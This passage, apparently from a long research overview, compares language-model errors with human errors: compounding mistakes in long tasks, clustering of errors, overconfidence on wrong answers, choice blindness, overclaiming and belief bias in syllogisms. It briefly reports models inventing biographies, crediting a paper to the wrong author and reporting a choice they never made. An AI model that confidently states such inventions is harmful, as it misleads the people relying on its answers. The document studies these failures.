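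Running each task several times helps separate these explanations, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read in the longer version. A model that gets 99% of steps right in a ten-step task may therefore do worse than 99% from the start of a hundred-step task, so simply multiplying the short task's per-step accuracy would overestimate the model's success on the long one.

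#### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

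This is compatible with a constant failure rate up to the first mistake, because it concerns only the steps after it. If one mistake makes the whole task fail, the later error rate doesn't matter, and a model with 99% accuracy per step still has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If the model can continue after a mistake, the later rate can make a large difference. With a constant 1% error rate, the model makes an average of one mistake in 100 steps. If the rate instead rises to 10% after the first mistake, the average is about 4.3, and most of the mistakes come after the first.

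Reasoning may offer less protection than Sinha and colleagues found. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared the correctness of each part of a long answer with the share of earlier parts that were right. Reasoning models were far more accurate overall, but they too did worse after mistakes. Models recovered better when writing code than on other tasks. Part of the link between earlier and later mistakes could arise without one causing the other, because a model will tend to make errors both early and late in its answer to a problem that is hard for it.

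## How model failures compare with human failures

People also repeat their mistakes, go wrong in long tasks and state falsehoods with confidence. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that model errors still differ in kind, because of how weird they are rather than how common or serious they are.

People mostly make mistakes at the edge of what they know, so their mistakes cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often answer "I don't know" when asked more. Schneier and Sanders argue that models show neither pattern. A model's errors seem to come at random times and on any topic, so its output might be as likely to contain a calculus mistake as the claim that cabbages eat goats. Its wrong answers are also worded as confidently as its right ones.

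If the essay is right, many familiar safeguards won't work on models. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. These safeguards depend on knowing where mistakes tend to happen. The essay gives examples instead of measurements, but several studies have since tested people and models on the same tasks.

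### Where the errors fall

The claim that model errors don't cluster has held up worst. Claude Opus 5.5 failed the same questions again and again, and the best models' errors on Humanity's First Exam came from a few families of prompts. But the clusters can be in places where people wouldn't look. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared models with people on Japanese quiz questions. Models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about equally well either way. A quiz player has no reason to think about Wikipedia entries, so errors with a clear pattern could easily look random. (The human results came from contests with buzzers, so the conditions were not quite the same.)

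Models also tend to be less accurate on questions that people find harder, though the relationship is far from perfect. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for 2,000 mathematics questions with the accuracy of 35 models. The correlation was about −0.5, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as rated difficulty rose and 0 would mean no relationship.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested a more recent model on 200 Dutch puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to one word. For example, *advocaat* is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each puzzle.

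| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the 43 puzzles that no person solved, so human failure on a puzzle doesn't mean the model will fail too. But by these figures, about half of the model's errors were on those puzzles, which make up only a fifth of the test.

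By contrast, Kelly and colleagues found in Humanity's First Exam that, across 19 kinds of task, models tended to do better on the kinds that people found harder. The choice of prompts probably explains much of this result, because the exam leaves out tasks that are hard for both models and people, such as research mathematics, and most tasks that are easy for both.

Brittleness also has a human counterpart. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one, a pan of soup is on the stove, Ali turns the stove on, and the reader must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models did well. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder". When a second group of 70 people later saw again some of the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their errors and even justify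 them, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

If the stove counts as a trick because people normally assume that a detail is there for a reason, the same excuse applies to the models that subtracted five small kiwis from Oliver's total.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. They altered activity inside models and found that neurons responding to a problem's specific content contributed more to humanlike answers than neurons responding to its abstract structure. They couldn't run that experiment on people, so their conclusion about human reasoning rests on people and models behaving similarly. That similarity was weaker in the best models. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) scored higher than people (71%), but their answers matched people's less closely than those of Gemma 4 12B, which was much less accurate.

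People and models with similar scores can make different mistakes. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people and models had to recall strings of digits. When both failed on the same string, they often made different errors. By contrast, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found a similar mix of error types in people and models on 56 reasoning tasks, although the order of the tasks affected people more consistently.

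### Confidence in wrong answers

The evidence on confidence supports Schneier and Sanders better. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) asked 87 people 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan and gave GPT-4 the same questions 87 times. After each answer, they asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100%.

| Format | People: accuracy | People: confidence when right / wrong | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: confidence when right / wrong |
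|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 78% / 57% | 87% | 96% / 91% |
| Four options | 73% | 77% / 51% | 88% | 96% / 99% |
| Open answer | 52% | 74% / 36% | 78% | 96% / 85% |

When people answered an open-ended question incorrectly, they usually recognized that they might be wrong, whereas GPT-4 was still 85% confident in its wrong answers. Yet GPT-4's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as people's did on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.81. Its confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong, but it varied within such a narrow range near the top of the scale that a reader would hardly notice the difference.

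GPT-4's AUROC on the four-option questions was 0.40, which is worse than chance. But it missed only two or three of the 20 questions in a typical run, so a couple of misleading questions could account for the low score. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so newer models may perform differently.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models. In one task, a model was given a person's sex and current age and had to guess the age at which they would die, then state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. When the task was easier, the models tended to be underconfident.

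In the 1970s, psychologists found the same "hard–easy effect" in people, who were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because any judge whose confidence responds only partly to difficulty will show the effect. Michael and colleagues also measured how much each model's confidence responded to difficulty, on a scale where 0 means roughly that it followed difficulty exactly and 1 that it didn't respond at all. Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73, so the flat confidence that Schneier and Sanders describe was mostly a feature of non-reasoning models.

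Direct comparisons with people have given mixed results. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that three older models were less sensitive to difficulty than people. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* had people and chatbots make predictions, and in its first experiment neither group was consistently better at judging its own accuracy.

Models can also favor an answer because it is their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers almost no chance of being right when a user supplied them, but up to a 60% chance when the same answers appeared as the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to keep an earlier answer, but not if the researchers attributed that answer to another model. People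 do something similar when they remember their past choices as better than they were.

### How people make things up

Healthy people can invent explanations without realising it. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), participants chose the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that the explanations for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly, including in how certain and specific they were.

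Psychologists call this choice blindness, though some participants may notice more than they admit. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports signs of this in people's pupils and behavior.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers, and they failed to notice 91% of the 200 times their choice was swapped for the other answer. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

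Wu also told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, far less often than people did. But the models' earlier choices and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the people could no longer see both answers side by side. When the earlier turn contained only a label such as "B", DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim.

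A model can report a choice it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When they later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten, because nothing in the conversation had recorded one. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave 8 a probability of about 99.9%. The people in the face experiment had lost track of a real choice, but a model that writes nothing down may never have made one, so similar false reports can have different causes.

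People also claim to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. For *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning had 100 people rate their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of them invented, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some terms were fake did not remove the pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes another experiment, in which an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert. They then claimed more familiarity with invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon.

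This resembles what happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. In both cases, familiarity with a subject seems to have substituted for knowledge of a particular fact. But the participants only had to give a rating, so the study doesn't show that they would have written a long, confident explanation of annualized credit.

In a related illusion, people overestimate how well they can explain things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

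Trying to explain how a zip works makes people less confident that they understand it, whereas models may become more confident after seeing an answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues reduced models' overconfidence by asking for their confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt. The tasks were very different, so this is only a hint that overconfidence in people and in models has opposite remedies.

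Medical confabulation is more severe than any of these illusions. It can follow brain damage or disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may describe going to the office yesterday, believe the story and try to leave for work. The patient's own memory, or the ability to check it, has failed, whereas the healthy person in the face experiment accepted a false premise that someone else had planted.

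Models that invent biographies resemble patients with damaged memories who fill gaps without any evident intention to deceive. But the comparison is loose, because some models have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar.

### When belief overrides logic

The clearest shared pattern is that people and models both let what they believe affect how they judge an argument. Consider two arguments:

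- All cats are animals. Some animals have tails. So some cats have tails.
- All cats are animals. Some animals are fish. So some cats are fish.

Neither argument is valid, because the animals with tails might not include any cats. People are much more likely to accept the first, because its conclusion is true. In one earlier experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

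In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people and to models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. An unbelievable conclusion therefore helps a reader reject a bad argument but can also lead them to reject a good one. For people and most of the models, the stronger effect was a tendency to accept any argument with a believable conclusion.

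The researchers also used a puzzle with four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the task is to choose the two cards that could show the rule to be false. The right choice is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. People do better when the rule is about something familiar, such as checking the ages of people drinking alcohol. Models also did better with realistic rules, but their mistakes differed from people's. They chose the 3 less often and cards like the F more often, although this depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers.

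Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied human errors from their training text. Alternatively, models and people may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which makes believability a useful shortcut.

The shared bias has nearly disappeared in some later models, which have become less like people on syllogisms by making fewer mistakes. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured how much more accurate models were when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was 46.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and 31.6 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. Human reasoners have not improved in the same way. Even academic mathematicians have solved the abstract card puzzle less than half the time.

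### What a fair comparison needs

Testing people and models under different conditions can make their abilities look different when they aren't. An earlier study had found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

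The people had practised, so a fair test would also give the models examples, although one could object that the examples taught the models the answer. Millière and Rathkopf recommend matching instructions, examples and motivation as far as possible, as psychologists try to do when they compare people with animals.

Time to think also affects how well both people and models do. In the card puzzle, only the slowest 15% of people, who spent more than 80 seconds, did better than chance, and only with realistic rules. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% of the Dutch puzzles with maximum reasoning and 69.9% with none. Comparing hurried people with a model allowed to reason at length, or the reverse, would partly measure the difference in thinking time.

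The choice of people also affects the result. Two volunteers who attempted all 200 Dutch puzzles solved 49.5% and 61% of them, and champion puzzlers would presumably have done better. A study that reports only an average can't show whether a model falls outside the human range.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating an unfamiliar method as a sign of incompetence. A model can add if its procedure works for new numbers, even if no person uses that procedure. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) go further and question whether tests designed for people suit models at all. That is a good reason to design other tests as well, but finding out whether model errors differ from human ones requires giving models and people the same questions.

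### Different errors or different circumstances?

Some apparent differences between models and people come from the test conditions. One volunteer failed to give the expected answer on 79 of the Dutch puzzles, leaving 47 of those blank. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 28 and left seven of those blank, all because it reached its reasoning limit. The volunteer was free to skip a puzzle, but the prompt asked the model for a single word and nothing else, so these counts don't establish that the volunteer was better at recognizing when not to answer. A better test would give both the same option to decline and the same penalty for an error.

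Reputational risk is harder to match between people and models. A lawyer who invents a case knows they risk a fine and the loss of their career. A chatbot faces no such consequence in the conversation, although its developer can penalise invention during training. If people made things up as often as models do when their incentives were equally weak, incentives would explain the difference. No study described here has made this comparison with current models.

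The same error rate can be much more dangerous when many people rely on one model. Suppose that pharmacists get 2% of questions about drug combinations wrong, with different pharmacists making different mistakes. A model also gets 2% wrong, but always the same questions. If a million people ask pharmacists about a combination the model gets wrong, about 20,000 get a wrong answer, and a second pharmacist will usually correct it. If they all ask the model, they all get the same wrong answer, and asking again won't help.

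If a million people ask each of the 50 questions, the pharmacists and the model give the same total number of wrong answers. A regulator would still have good reason to treat them differently. One mistake by the model could harm far more people before anyone noticed, though its developer could then correct it for everyone at once. Asking a second model is also a weaker safeguard than asking a second pharmacist if both models make the same mistake.
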